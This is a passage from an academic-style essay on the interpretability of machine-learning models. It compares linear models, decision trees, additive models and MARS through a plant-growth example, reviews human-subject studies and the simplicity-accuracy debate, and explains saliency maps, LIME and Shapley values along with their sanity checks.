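Here I is 1 if the input lies in the region and 0 otherwise, so exactly one term counts for any plant.

Räz discusses CART (classification and regression trees), a standard method for building trees. The computer tries every input and every threshold, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest squared error when each side predicts its own average. It then splits each part in the same way. Afterwards it prunes the tree by adding a penalty to the error for each leaf. If splitting the wet places by temperature reduces the total squared error by 40, the computer keeps the split when the penalty is 30 per leaf but removes it when the penalty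 is 50.

Raising the temperature by two degrees often doesn't change this tree's prediction. At 500 mm, going from 12 to 14 degrees leaves the prediction at 9 cm, while going from 14 to 16 crosses the threshold and raises it by 5 cm. At 300 mm, the prediction is 5 cm at any temperature.

According to Räz, the tree is easy to grasp because a few yes-or-no tests describe each region. If the computer could divide the inputs into rectangles in any way, some regions might take a long time to describe. Splitting one part at a time prevents this. A drawing of the tree also shows all the regions, even when there are too many inputs to graph.

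Lipton's doubt about size also applies to trees, and Räz thinks it is more serious here. A tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, as long as no two identical inputs have different labels. It could have a separate leaf for each of 2,000 plants. Räz therefore regards only small trees as interpretable, and treats "small" as a matter of degree. The number of available inputs matters much less. If the botanist had recorded 1,000 quantities and the tree used only temperature and rainfall, a reader could ignore the other 998.

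Räz writes that linear models, unlike trees, "intrinsically do not overfit the data". This is too strong, because a linear model with 500 weights can usually fit data on 400 wheat varieties perfectly. But even then, the linear model would be easier to grasp than the overgrown tree, because each gene would have one constant effect, whereas the tree would have a separate rule for every plant.

### Generalised additive models

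The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani invented generalised additive models in the 1980s. These models replace each weight with a curve:

f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ)

The usual training method, backfitting, works on one curve at a time. The computer fits a temperature curve to whatever growth the current rainfall curve leaves unexplained, then fits a new rainfall curve to what the temperature curve leaves unexplained, and continues until the curves stop changing. The curves it finds seldom have neat formulas, but suppose that these do:

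f(T, R) = 9 − 0.05(T − 20)² + 0.3√R

Growth is greatest at 20 degrees, and extra rain helps less and less. Whatever the rainfall, going from 12 to 14 degrees adds 1.4 cm of growth, and going from 24 to 26 takes away 1 cm.

According to Räz, these models are interpretable because the contributions still add up. Since the effect of temperature never depends on rainfall, the botanist can plot the two curves separately, and together they show the whole function. With ten inputs, nobody could draw the function as a single surface, but the botanist could still plot ten curves. Each curve is harder to interpret than a single weight, however, because you can't infer its slope at 24 degrees from its slope at 12. The standard method also fits a curve to every input, even those that contribute almost nothing, so 500 genes would require 500 plots.

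An additive model also cannot represent the rule that warmth helps only when there is enough water, but the tree can do so with two tests.

### Multivariate adaptive regression splines

Friedman (1991), in *Multivariate Adaptive Regression Splines*, introduced a method, MARS for short, that can express ideas of this kind without the tree's sudden jumps. Its building blocks are hinge functions such as max(0, T − 10), which is zero up to 10 degrees and then rises by one for each degree. The units of many neural networks use the same kind of function. A MARS model is a weighted sum in which each term hₘ is a hinge function or a product of several:

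f(X) = β₀ + β₁h₁(X) + β₂h₂(X) + … + βₘhₘ(X)

The computer starts with a constant. At each step it tries multiplying the terms it already has by new pairs of hinge functions, and adds the pair that reduces the error most. Once the model has grown too large, the computer removes the least useful terms one by one. Suppose that this leaves:

f(T, R) = 5 + 0.02 × max(0, T − 10) × max(0, R − 400)

At 500 mm of rain, the product is 0.02 × 2 × 100 = 4 at 12 degrees and 0.02 × 4 × 100 = 8 at 14 degrees, so the two extra degrees add 4 cm. They add nothing at 300 mm, because the rainfall hinge is zero. Once both inputs are above their thresholds, each degree adds 2 cm at 500 mm and 6 cm at 700 mm.

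A long list of such terms is not very informative in the order the computer found them. Friedman pointed out that people can rewrite the model to separate the contribution of each input from the joint contributions of several inputs. Suppose the botanist's model had two more terms, 0.01 × max(0, R − 200) and −0.008 × max(0, R − 600). Together, these give a curve for rainfall alone, which rises by 1 cm per 100 mm between 200 and 600 mm and by 0.2 cm per 100 mm above that. Temperature appears only in the remaining product, so it matters only in combination with rain. Statisticians call this rearrangement an ANOVA decomposition, after the analysis of variance.

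A reader can plot the effect of a single input as a curve and the joint effect of two inputs as a surface. Products of three or more inputs are much harder to picture, so the modeller can limit how many hinge functions the computer may multiply together. A limit of one makes the model additive.

The table shows how far the predicted growth changes, in centimetres, when the temperature rises by two degrees.

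| Model | 12 to 14 degrees, 500 mm | 12 to 14 degrees, 300 mm | 14 to 16 degrees, 500 mm | 24 to 26 degrees, 500 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Tree | 0 | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| Additive | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| MARS | +4 | 0 | +4 | +4 |

For the linear model, any one of these answers gives the other three. For the additive model, an answer at one rainfall holds at every rainfall but not at every temperature. For the MARS model, an answer also holds at other temperatures above 10 degrees, but the botanist has to recalculate it for each rainfall. For the tree, an answer applies only within its own region.

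### Two ways to grasp a function

Highly interpretable functions seem to have no mathematical property in common, which suggests that interpretability is not one property. Räz considers the obvious candidates and finds that small trees lack them all. Their functions need not be linear, smooth or continuous, and a tree's prediction can rise and then fall as an input increases. The only functions that are both linear models and trees are constants, such as a model that predicts 9 cm for every plant.

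Räz concludes that there are two paradigms of interpretability. People grasp a linear model through the form of its function. They can work from the bottom up, because the function's behaviour at one point reveals its behaviour everywhere. They grasp a tree through the form of its partition, which is how it divides the possible inputs into regions. Here they have to work from the top down, starting with all the regions and then looking up the value in each.

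The plant models show that a function that is simple in one form can be hard to approximate in the other. For temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees and rainfall up to 1,000 mm, a tree would need at least 400 leaves to stay within half a centimetre of the linear model. This is because the linear prediction could vary by at most 1 cm within each leaf, and the largest region where this holds covers 1 degree by 50 mm. A linear model would also approximate the tree poorly. The tree's prediction jumps from 5 to 14 cm when rainfall passes 400 mm in a warm place. A linear model cannot jump, so some of its predictions near that threshold must differ from the tree's by about 4.5 cm or more.

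MARS combines the two paradigms to some extent. Its hinge functions divide up the inputs as a tree does, and between the thresholds each of them is a straight line. But Räz points out that the choice between the paradigms comes back when the computer decides how far to prune the model. It chooses the model with the lowest value of:

(average squared error) / (1 − C/N)²

N is the number of training examples and C measures complexity. In a common version, C = r + cK, where r is the number of terms, K is the number of thresholds and c is usually between 2 and 4. If c is 2, a model with four terms and four thresholds has a complexity of 12, and counts as simpler than a model with seven terms and three thresholds, which has a complexity of 13. If c is 4, the first model's complexity is 20 and the second's is 19, so the second counts as simpler. According to Räz, no theory determines how to trade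 off the two kinds of simplicity, so modellers must choose on practical grounds, such as accuracy.

### Four dimensions without a single score

Räz identifies four things that affect how interpretable a model is:

* the number of inputs
* the size of the model, such as how many weights or leaves it has
* how far the effect of a single input departs from a straight line
* how many inputs interact, and in how complex a way

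The number of inputs matters mostly through its effect on the model's size, since readers can ignore inputs the model does not use. Deep networks do poorly on all four criteria.

These dimensions are enough to rank some models. The botanist's linear model is at least as simple as the additive one in every respect, since both have two inputs and no interactions, and straight lines are simpler than curves. But we can't use the dimensions alone to rank the additive model against the MARS model. The additive model allows complicated curves but no interactions, while the MARS model has an interaction but uses only straight pieces joined at a bend. To rank them, we would have to decide how many bends in a curve add as much complexity as one interaction.

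Fixed weights for the four dimensions would not solve the problem either, because a feature can be harmless in one kind of model and confusing in another. Räz considers the suggestion that a model stops being interpretable once more than two inputs interact, since people can no longer plot the result. A tree that tests temperature, rainfall, soil and altitude in turn may have an interaction among all four, but a reader can easily follow it as four yes-or-no tests. A product of four hinge functions would be much harder to follow.

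A strict definition of interpretability is also unlikely without a single score. We could call a model interpretable if and only if its degree of interpretability is at least d, but this requires a single degree and a good reason for choosing d. Räz concludes elsewhere that formal criteria for functional interpretability are very hard, perhaps impossible, to specify, because simplicity takes different forms.

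### Measuring interpretability by description length

Physicists have suggested a way to score interpretability with a single number. Gambhir and colleagues write that interpretability can be seen as analogous to a model's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A thousand digits that repeat "01" have a short description, while a thousand digits from coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. The measure fits many ordinary judgements. For example, Newton's law of gravity is one short formula with one constant, and physicists can tell from its form alone that it allows closed orbits.

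No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every possible function, but researchers have practical substitutes. In symbolic regression, a computer searches for a formula that fits the data and usually penalizes complex formulas, for example by counting their symbols. If every number, input and operation in the plant models counts as one symbol, the linear model has 9, the tree 11, the additive model 13 and the MARS model 15.

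This ranking looks reasonable, but it depends on the list of operations. If the hinge function counts as one operation instead of a subtraction, a zero and a maximum, the MARS model drops from 15 symbols to 11, which makes it as short as the tree and shorter than the additive model. For Kolmogorov complexity, mathematicians have proved that changing the programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for very long descriptions, but it can easily exceed the differences between models as small as these. The decision that Räz says modellers must make therefore remains, because someone has to choose the language.

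Some functions are also short but have outputs that people can't predict. For example, a one-line program can start with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replace x with 4x(1 − x), 50 times in all. Changing the tenth decimal place of the starting number usually gives a completely different result. Gambhir and colleagues compare deep networks with pseudo-random number generators, whose output people could predict in principle but not in practice. The comparison makes sense for networks but is awkward for the proposed measure, because many such generators are only a few lines long.

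Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, discuss a real formula with a similar problem. It gives the energy stored in a stretched material as a function of three quantities that describe the deformation. Other researchers obtained it from a neural network with very few connections and called it interpretable because it fits on one line. It has only 11 fitted numbers, but they sit inside exponentials, powers and a logarithm, and Rowan and Doostan observe that nobody can interpret its mathematical form by looking at it. The linear model of wheat yield has 501 fitted numbers, but each of its weights is easy to read.

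Description length also does not reflect how much the way a function is written affects how easy it is to understand. A function has the same Kolmogorov complexity however it is written. Regrouping the terms of a MARS model leaves the function unchanged but lets a reader see at once which inputs act alone and which act together. A network might also compute a function that has a very short description nobody has found, and the function's low complexity would not help anyone who had only the weights.

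Gambhir and colleagues offer the comparison only as an analogy and describe their ranking of models as subjective. They rank formulas with few parameters as the most interpretable, followed by simpler machine-learning methods such as collections of decision trees, then deep networks, and last the models that companies keep secret. Ranking whole types of model hides differences in size. By Räz's criteria, an average of 500 large trees would be much harder to grasp than a network with nine parameters.

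### Short equations without a known meaning

Rowan and Doostan, who criticize the emphasis on brevity, reviewed 16 works on discovering equations from data. All 16 linked interpretability to short, sparse equations. Half also linked it to transparency, meaning that people can easily infer how an equation behaves over a wide range of inputs. Only two linked it to mechanism, the physical meaning of the terms.

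Rowan and Doostan argue that a short equation may have no known mechanism. Suppose a computer finds an equation for how the concentration of a substance changes in a moving fluid. Physicists recognise three of its terms as the effects of the current, diffusion and a chemical reaction. The fourth term is just as short, but nobody knows what it stands for. Kepler's laws of planetary motion also had no known mechanism until Newton derived them about 70 years later. Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable when scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or when it supplies a measured part of a model they can derive. By this definition, the energy formula is interpretable despite its form, because physicists know it describes how a material stores energy.

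These examples do not count against description length as a measure of functional interpretability. Kepler could see from his third law that a planet four times as far from the Sun takes eight times as long to go round it, so he grasped the function very well. He did not know why planets obey it, but that is a question about the world, which Räz deliberately sets aside. Physicists, by contrast, know what the energy formula is about but cannot foresee its values. Räz's restriction is useful because it separates understanding a function from understanding what it describes, but high functional interpretability may therefore not give scientists the kind of understanding they want most.

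### Whether a varied notion can be clear

Krishnan complained that "interpretability" has no precise meaning, and Lipton called it ill-defined. Räz replies that the notion is varied but that this does no harm. Mathematicians prove theorems by many methods and can still check whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, people can say exactly what they understand about a linear model or a decision tree, even though they understand the two in different ways.

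The comparison with proofs works only if all the models can be judged by one standard, as all proofs are judged by whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Räz's cases suggest judging models by whether people can tell what the function does without running it. By this standard, the four models are interpretable in the same sense, but for different reasons.

Even with a common standard, the results depend on what people ask. If the botanist wants to know how much growth two more degrees would add, the linear model gives the easiest answer. If the botanist wants to know which conditions produce 14 cm of growth, the tree shows in one line that they are more than 400 mm of rain and more than 15 degrees. In the linear model, 14 degrees with 500 mm gives 14 cm, but so do 16 degrees with 400 mm and countless other combinations. A researcher could combine the answers to many such questions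 into one score, but the score would depend on how often each kind of question came up. Räz is therefore right that there is no single degree of interpretability, though this is due as much to people's questions as to the mathematics.

This answers the complaint about meaning for the models that Räz examines, but not Krishnan's other claim, that people want interpretability only as a means to something else. Räz also considers only models that predict a quantity from continuous inputs, and admits that the methods for grasping them will not carry over directly to deep networks. With both additive and MARS models, people first use the form of the function to break it into parts and then plot the parts. This two-step approach may carry over, but researchers would first have to find a way to break a deep network into parts simple enough to plot.

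## Whether simplicity helps people understand, and what it costs

Statisticians often prefer models with fewer adjustable parameters because these may predict new cases better. That advantage is separate from being easy to understand, though the two are easily confused. Each needs its own evidence, and the model that predicts best may not be the one people understand best.

### Simplicity that helps prediction

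In 1994, the philosophers of science Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to explain why scientists should care about simplicity, without assuming that nature is simple. Data contain noise, and a model with many adjustable parameters will fit some of the noise along with the real pattern. This overfitting makes the model worse at predicting new data.

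Akaike's theorem estimates how large this effect is on average. The usual form of his criterion is:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, and L is the probability that the model gives to the observed data with its best-fitting parameter values. A lower score is better. The term −2 ln L measures fit, and adding a parameter can never make the fit worse. The term 2k corrects for this. With enough data, the fitted values partly fit noise, which raises ln L about k/2 above its value at the ideal parameters. On new data, the fitted values do worse than the ideal ones, again by about k/2. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to new data by about k, and the correction is 2k because the formula also doubles ln L.

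When errors follow a bell curve, the score is N ln(s) + 2k plus a constant, where N is the number of cases, s is the average squared error, and k is the number of fitted numbers in the model. Suppose a botanist has measured 50 plants. A linear model with four fitted numbers has an average squared error of 4.0, and a more flexible model with ten has an error of 3.6. Their scores are 77.3 and 84.0, so the linear model, which has the lower score, should predict better. If the botanist had measured 500 plants and found the same errors, the scores would be 701.1 and 660.5, and the flexible model should predict better.

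The flexible model is as hard to understand with 500 plants as with 50, so the criterion cannot measure how easy a model is to understand. The criterion would also give a penalty of only 22 to the baffling one-line formula for a stretched material, but 1,002 to the linear model of wheat yield, which is much easier to read.

The argument also gives no general reason to prefer small models to deep networks. Akaike's theorem assumes that there are enough data to determine a model's parameters, and for deep networks there often are not. Grote notes that these networks seem to keep improving as they grow, even when they effectively memorise their training data.

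### People who could see the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simple models help people, in four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some participants could see its weights. The researchers built the models to give identical prices for the ordinary apartments in the test, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

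The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The table shows the average results for ten ordinary apartments.

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate |
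|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output only when the formula was short. People who saw the two-feature model's weights were by far the most accurate, but those who saw eight weights were the least accurate, even though anyone could work through eight multiplications with a calculator.

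Simplicity did not make people more willing to follow the model's advice. People who saw the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than people given a black box with eight features. All the groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price predictions.

The researchers also tested whether people noticed mistakes. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not, although the researchers had expected them to catch the mistake. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, showed the same pattern on all three measures.

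In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. Visible weights no longer made them worse at catching mistakes, and simplicity still did not make them follow the model more closely. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment's odd features. They tested this with 800 more people, some of whom saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Without the warning, people who saw the weights estimated the price of the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, and those who did not see them estimated $1.32 million. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million.

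The tasks were short and the participants had no special training, so scientists who work with a model for months may do better. The researchers themselves used the visible weights to find the bathroom problem and design the apartment that exposed it. Visible weights can therefore help someone looking for faults in a model, even though they can distract someone estimating a price.

### Complex models that people can predict

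More recent experiments suggest that people can sometimes predict a model's behavior even when the model isn't simple. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 Americans a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practicing with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

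The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm correctly if and only if it used a concept that comes readily to mind, the concept formed a single unit, and the algorithm applied it as the person would. People were right 85% of the time about algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% of the time about the rest, compared with 50% for guessing. One predictable algorithm ranked posts by how a large language model rated their writing. Ranking posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation was unpredictable, although it is trivial to compute.

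The participants had to work out the rule from examples. Anyone told to count commas could easily have predicted that ranking, so the study does not show that simple published formulas are hard to follow. The third condition also comes close to guaranteeing success, because people will predict an algorithm well if it makes the same judgements they would. But the study shows that a model can have billions of parameters and still be predictable. That finding is less useful to scientists who hope a network has found something new, since the predictable algorithms relied on concepts people already had.

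People can also predict a model's output correctly without knowing what the model is doing. In Popowski and colleagues' study, 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time, even though their description of the algorithm matched it poorly or not at all. For example, someone who thought an algorithm ranked posts by retweets could do well if it ranked them by likes, because popular posts tend to have many of both.

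*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a study of 200 people. Participants saw graphs of measurements over time, with highlighting meant to show which part a simulated AI had used to classify each graph. After 20 practice rounds, they predicted the AI's decisions in 20 more. Even when the highlighting was fully correct, only some people did well above chance, and some made accurate predictions but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

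Researchers who compare models often measure their size instead of running such experiments. Billa et al. (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, counted the non-zero weights in linear models and the nodes in trees, because human judgements of comprehensibility are hard to standardise. They compared sizes only within each family of models, which is sensible because a number of weights can't be converted into an equivalent number of nodes. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), researchers cut equations for financial decisions down to short rules, and 36 respondents found the simpler forms easier. The study did not test whether people made better decisions with them. In the first apartment experiment, people said they were more confident in the visible two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow it more closely.

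### Whether simple models are less accurate

If simple models always predicted as well as complex ones, scientists would have little reason to put up with opacity. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks this is the usual situation for many kinds of data. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the choice between interpretability and accuracy "in general, a false dichotomy". Their theoretical argument concerns what they call the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The set contains every model f whose error L(f) is within a small margin ε of the best model's error:

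L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε

The argument has two premises.

1. Many datasets have large Rashomon sets.
2. A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model.

Many datasets can therefore be modelled both simply and accurately. For example, Rudin and colleagues built a decision tree with seven leaves from the credit data of about 10,000 people. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 73% for the best black box.

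The second premise depends on an assumption about where the simple models are. If they are spread throughout the space of possible models, a large region of that space will probably contain one. But a dataset can have many good models, none of them simple. Countless settings of a deep network's weights may recognise melanoma equally well, yet nobody has a short decision tree that does so from individual pixels. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel, so a test such as "pixel 4,012 is dark" gives almost no information about the skin.

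Rudin and colleagues recognise this limit. They distinguish tabular data, in which each entry, such as a patient's age or number of strokes, means something by itself, from raw data such as pixels and sound waves. For tabular data, they hold that all methods perform similarly after a little preparation, and that very small models can compete. For raw data, they use neural networks and try to make the networks themselves more interpretable.

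### Predicting aftershocks with two parameters

In a dispute about earthquakes, a simple model matched a complex one. In 2018, Phoebe DeVries and colleagues trained a deep network to predict where aftershocks would occur. They divided the ground around each earthquake into cubes five kilometres wide and, for each cube, gave the network 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress there. The network had six hidden layers of 50 units each and a total of 13,451 parameters.

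The network scored 0.849 at ranking cubes with aftershocks above cubes without them, for earthquakes outside its training data. This is the same ranking measure that Wu and Zhang used for their photographs. The Coulomb stress change, a standard measure of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping, scored 0.583.

In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network with logistic regression, which turns a linear model's output into a probability:

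p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bx))

Here x is a single number that summarises the change in stress, and a and b are the only parameters. This model scored 0.85.

The two parameters did not contribute to that score. As long as b is positive, a larger x always means a higher probability, so changing a or b does not change the ranking of the cubes. The model did well entirely because x was a good choice. DeVries and colleagues had reported that each of three simple stress measures accounted for more than 98% of the variation in their network's predictions. The network may have drawn attention to these measures, but seismologists could have tested them without it by ranking the cubes on each one.

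The case shows that a model's size can be a very poor guide to how complicated a problem is. It also supports Rudin's advice to try simple models first. But it falls within the limits that Rudin and colleagues set, because physicists had already summarized each earthquake as a short list of meaningful quantities. It provides little evidence about whether a two-parameter model could work directly from photographs or seismograph recordings.

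### Doubts about simple models in medicine

Grote distinguishes strong interpretability by design, which means using models such as regressions and small trees, from a moderate version that adds interpretable parts to deep networks. Much medical data consists of images, and the breakthrough studies in which models diagnosed disease from them as accurately as experts all used deep learning. Grote thinks a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to replace a network that performs extremely well at a clinical task.

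Grote's main example of the moderate version is a network for judging whether breast lesions are malignant, which Barnett and colleagues developed in 2021. It compares parts of a mammogram with typical examples it has learned, using expert radiologists' markings as a guide, so a radiologist can see which features the network treated as similar. The radiologists scored 0.91 on the ranking measure and the network about 0.07 less. To measure how much interpretability reduced performance, we would need to compare the network with an unrestricted one trained for the same task, rather than with radiologists. Grote points out that it is unclear how the two networks would compare.

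High test scores can also make unrestricted networks look better than they are. Grote describes a study of networks that detected Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the networks relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A network that cannot use such clues may score worse on the original test but better at another hospital. Grote regards this as a reason to prefer interpretable models in medicine, where mistakes have serious consequences. But he treats the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy as an empirical matter that new kinds of model could change. Whether interpretable models are more stable also has to be tested, since a short decision tree can rely on a misleading clue as easily as a network can.

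### Prediction and understanding in neuroscience

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. For example, she compares two methods of estimating arm movements from activity in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The older method, from 1986, assigns each neuron a preferred direction, weights it by how strongly the neuron fires and adds up the results. It relies on false assumptions, but neuroscientists can easily see how it works. A recurrent neural network from 2012 predicts more accurately but is opaque. Chirimuuta concludes that such models are "either very intelligible, or predictively accurate, but not both". Writing out the network's equations would not make it much easier to understand, because they are nonlinear and have too many terms for anyone to see what changing one would do.

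In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner accept that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that using them leaves scientists with less understanding of the brain. They imagine a system whose behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two of them, and understands his model perfectly. Alice has a more accurate model with all five, but when she uses it she leaves out the fifth and sometimes makes mistakes with the others. If the right answer is 34, Bob might predict 20 and Alice 31. Crook and Kästner conclude that Alice understands the system better than Bob does, although she understands her model less well.

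This example is not very persuasive against Chirimuuta. She already grants that complex models predict better, but doubts that they give scientists a qualitative sense of how a system behaves. Alice's better predictions do not show that Alice has this sense. Alice's model is also simple enough to use in her head, unlike a network with thousands of parameters. Crook and Kästner's broader account of understanding also includes answering many kinds of question about a system and being able to intervene in it, but the example tests only prediction.

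Research on working memory provides a better example. Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained recurrent networks to remember items during a delay. Some of the networks had connections whose strength could change briefly, as connections between neurons can. These networks coped better with losing connections than the others did, and their activity was more like that of the primate prefrontal cortex. The comparison gave neuroscientists some evidence about what such changes might do in the brain, without their having to follow every calculation in the networks.

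Chirimuuta's claim is therefore more plausible about single models than about everything scientists can learn by using them. Even for single models, it does not always hold. Crook and Kästner quote López-Rubio and Ratti (2021), who hold that as predictions improve, the possibility of a mechanistic explanation "necessarily decreases". In the aftershock case, however, greater accuracy did not require greater complexity. Replacing one measure of stress with another raised the score from 0.583 to 0.85 without making the model larger, though that does not prove that the new measure explains the aftershocks.

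### Which methods scientists use

Scientists still use simple models widely, but they are increasingly turning to deep learning. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of publications from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine-learning terms, and found that 4.9 million publications contained at least one. Of these, 11% contained "logistic regression", the most common term. "Linear regression" and "neural network" each appeared in 7%, and "deep learning" in 4%.

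These totals cover 35 years and don't show a recent change. Since 2016, the share of both kinds of regression has fallen, especially in the health and life sciences, while deep learning has grown rapidly. From 2015 to 2021, most of the growth came from networks that researchers could train themselves. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models, often commercial ones whose training data and weights researchers cannot inspect.

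Méndez Isla and colleagues conclude that predictive success is replacing interpretability as a standard of scientific knowledge, even in fields that used to require interpretable methods. Their counts are weaker evidence for this than for the change in methods. Regression's share can fall while the number of papers that use it grows, and scientists may not mention such a routine method in an abstract. Some of the growth in deep learning may also come from scientists analysing more images and text, for which regression was never a serious option.

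Another difficulty is that Méndez Isla and colleagues classify regression as a method of inference, used to understand how variables are related, and neural networks as methods of prediction. By this rule, Mignan and Broccardo's model would count as inference and DeVries and colleagues' network as prediction, although both teams were predicting the same aftershocks. We also cannot tell from the counts how many of the scientists who chose a deep network had first tried a two-parameter model.

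## Explaining a complex model by a simplified account

Scientists who choose a deep network over a simpler model can still look for a simpler account of it after training. Three common post-hoc methods are saliency maps, local surrogate models and Shapley values. They can give different answers about the same prediction, and a function with two inputs is enough to show why:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

Suppose this function predicts how many centimetres more than usual a plant will grow. Here x₁ is the temperature in degrees above 10, and x₂ is the rainfall above average in units of 100 mm, so a negative x₂ means a dry season. A plant at 12 degrees with average rain has the inputs (2, 0), and the prediction is 0.

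### Three methods and their questions

A saliency map shows how strongly a prediction would respond to a small change in each input. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which lists the function's slope for each input. For a photograph, the computer calculates one slope per pixel and highlights the pixels with the steepest slopes. For the plant, the slope for temperature equals x₂ and the slope for rainfall equals x₁, so the gradient at (2, 0) is (0, 2). A slightly higher temperature would not change the plant's growth, but extra rain would add 2 cm of growth per 100 mm.

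A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single input. The best-known method, LIME, comes from Marco Ribeiro and colleagues. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how it works. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out parts of a photograph, and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the resulting predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input.

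For the plant, four copies might be (3, 1), (3, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), with predictions of 3, −3, 1 and −1. The linear model that fits them best is 2x₂, which ignores temperature and is off by 1 cm on every copy. If the computer had changed each input by 0.1 instead of 1, the linear model would have been off by only 0.01 cm.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here they divide up the difference between a prediction and the prediction for some baseline input. The computer starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the prediction. It then averages the results over every possible order of switching. In symbols, the value for input j is:

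φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum covers every set J of inputs that leaves out j, and d is the number of inputs. The term v(J) is the prediction when the inputs in J have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values, averaged over the baseline cases if there are many. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

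With a baseline of (0, 0), every mixture of actual and baseline values gives the plant a prediction of 0, so both Shapley values are 0. With a baseline of (1, 1), the values are 0.5 for temperature and −1.5 for rainfall. They add up to −1, because the baseline prediction is 1 and the actual one is 0.

| Method | Question it answers | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast would the prediction change if this input changed slightly? | 0 | 2 |
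| Linear surrogate | Which linear formula best imitates the model near this case? | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | How much does this input contribute to the difference from the baseline prediction? | 0 | 0 |

None of these answers is wrong. The model makes the same prediction for the plant as for the baseline, so there is no difference to divide up. But a botanist would be mistaken to conclude from the Shapley value of 0 that watering would have no effect.

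There are also several kinds of Shapley value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts the interventional kind, which measures how the prediction changes when someone sets an input to its baseline value, with the conditional kind, which measures how the expected prediction changes when someone learns the input's value. The choice matters when inputs are correlated. If high ponds are nearly always cold, the interventional method may use the model's predictions for warm ponds at 2,500 metres, although the survey contained none. The conditional method avoids this, but it can give temperature a large score in a model that uses only altitude, because a pond's temperature helps predict its altitude.

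### Saliency maps of randomised networks

A saliency map may have little to do with the network, even if it looks convincing because it highlights the bird in a photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and recalculated the maps. The random weights destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that depended on this learning should have changed.

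Gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes while working back through the network, stayed almost the same. The bird also remained visible in maps from some other methods, which multiply each slope by the pixel's value or do something similar, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones. Multiplication helps explain why the bird remained visible, because a black pixel has a value of zero and so gets a score of zero whatever the network does. The outline of a white digit on a black background can therefore show through even when the weights are random.

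In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. A simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced maps much like those of some saliency methods.

A method whose maps stay the same when the network's weights are randomized can't help anyone find faults in the network. Passing the tests proves much less, since a map can change with the weights and still be misleading. Whether a method fails may also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this modified test. Researchers still use the 2018 test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers*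 (2025), for example, used it to check maps from a new kind of image classifier.

### Limits on what scores can reveal

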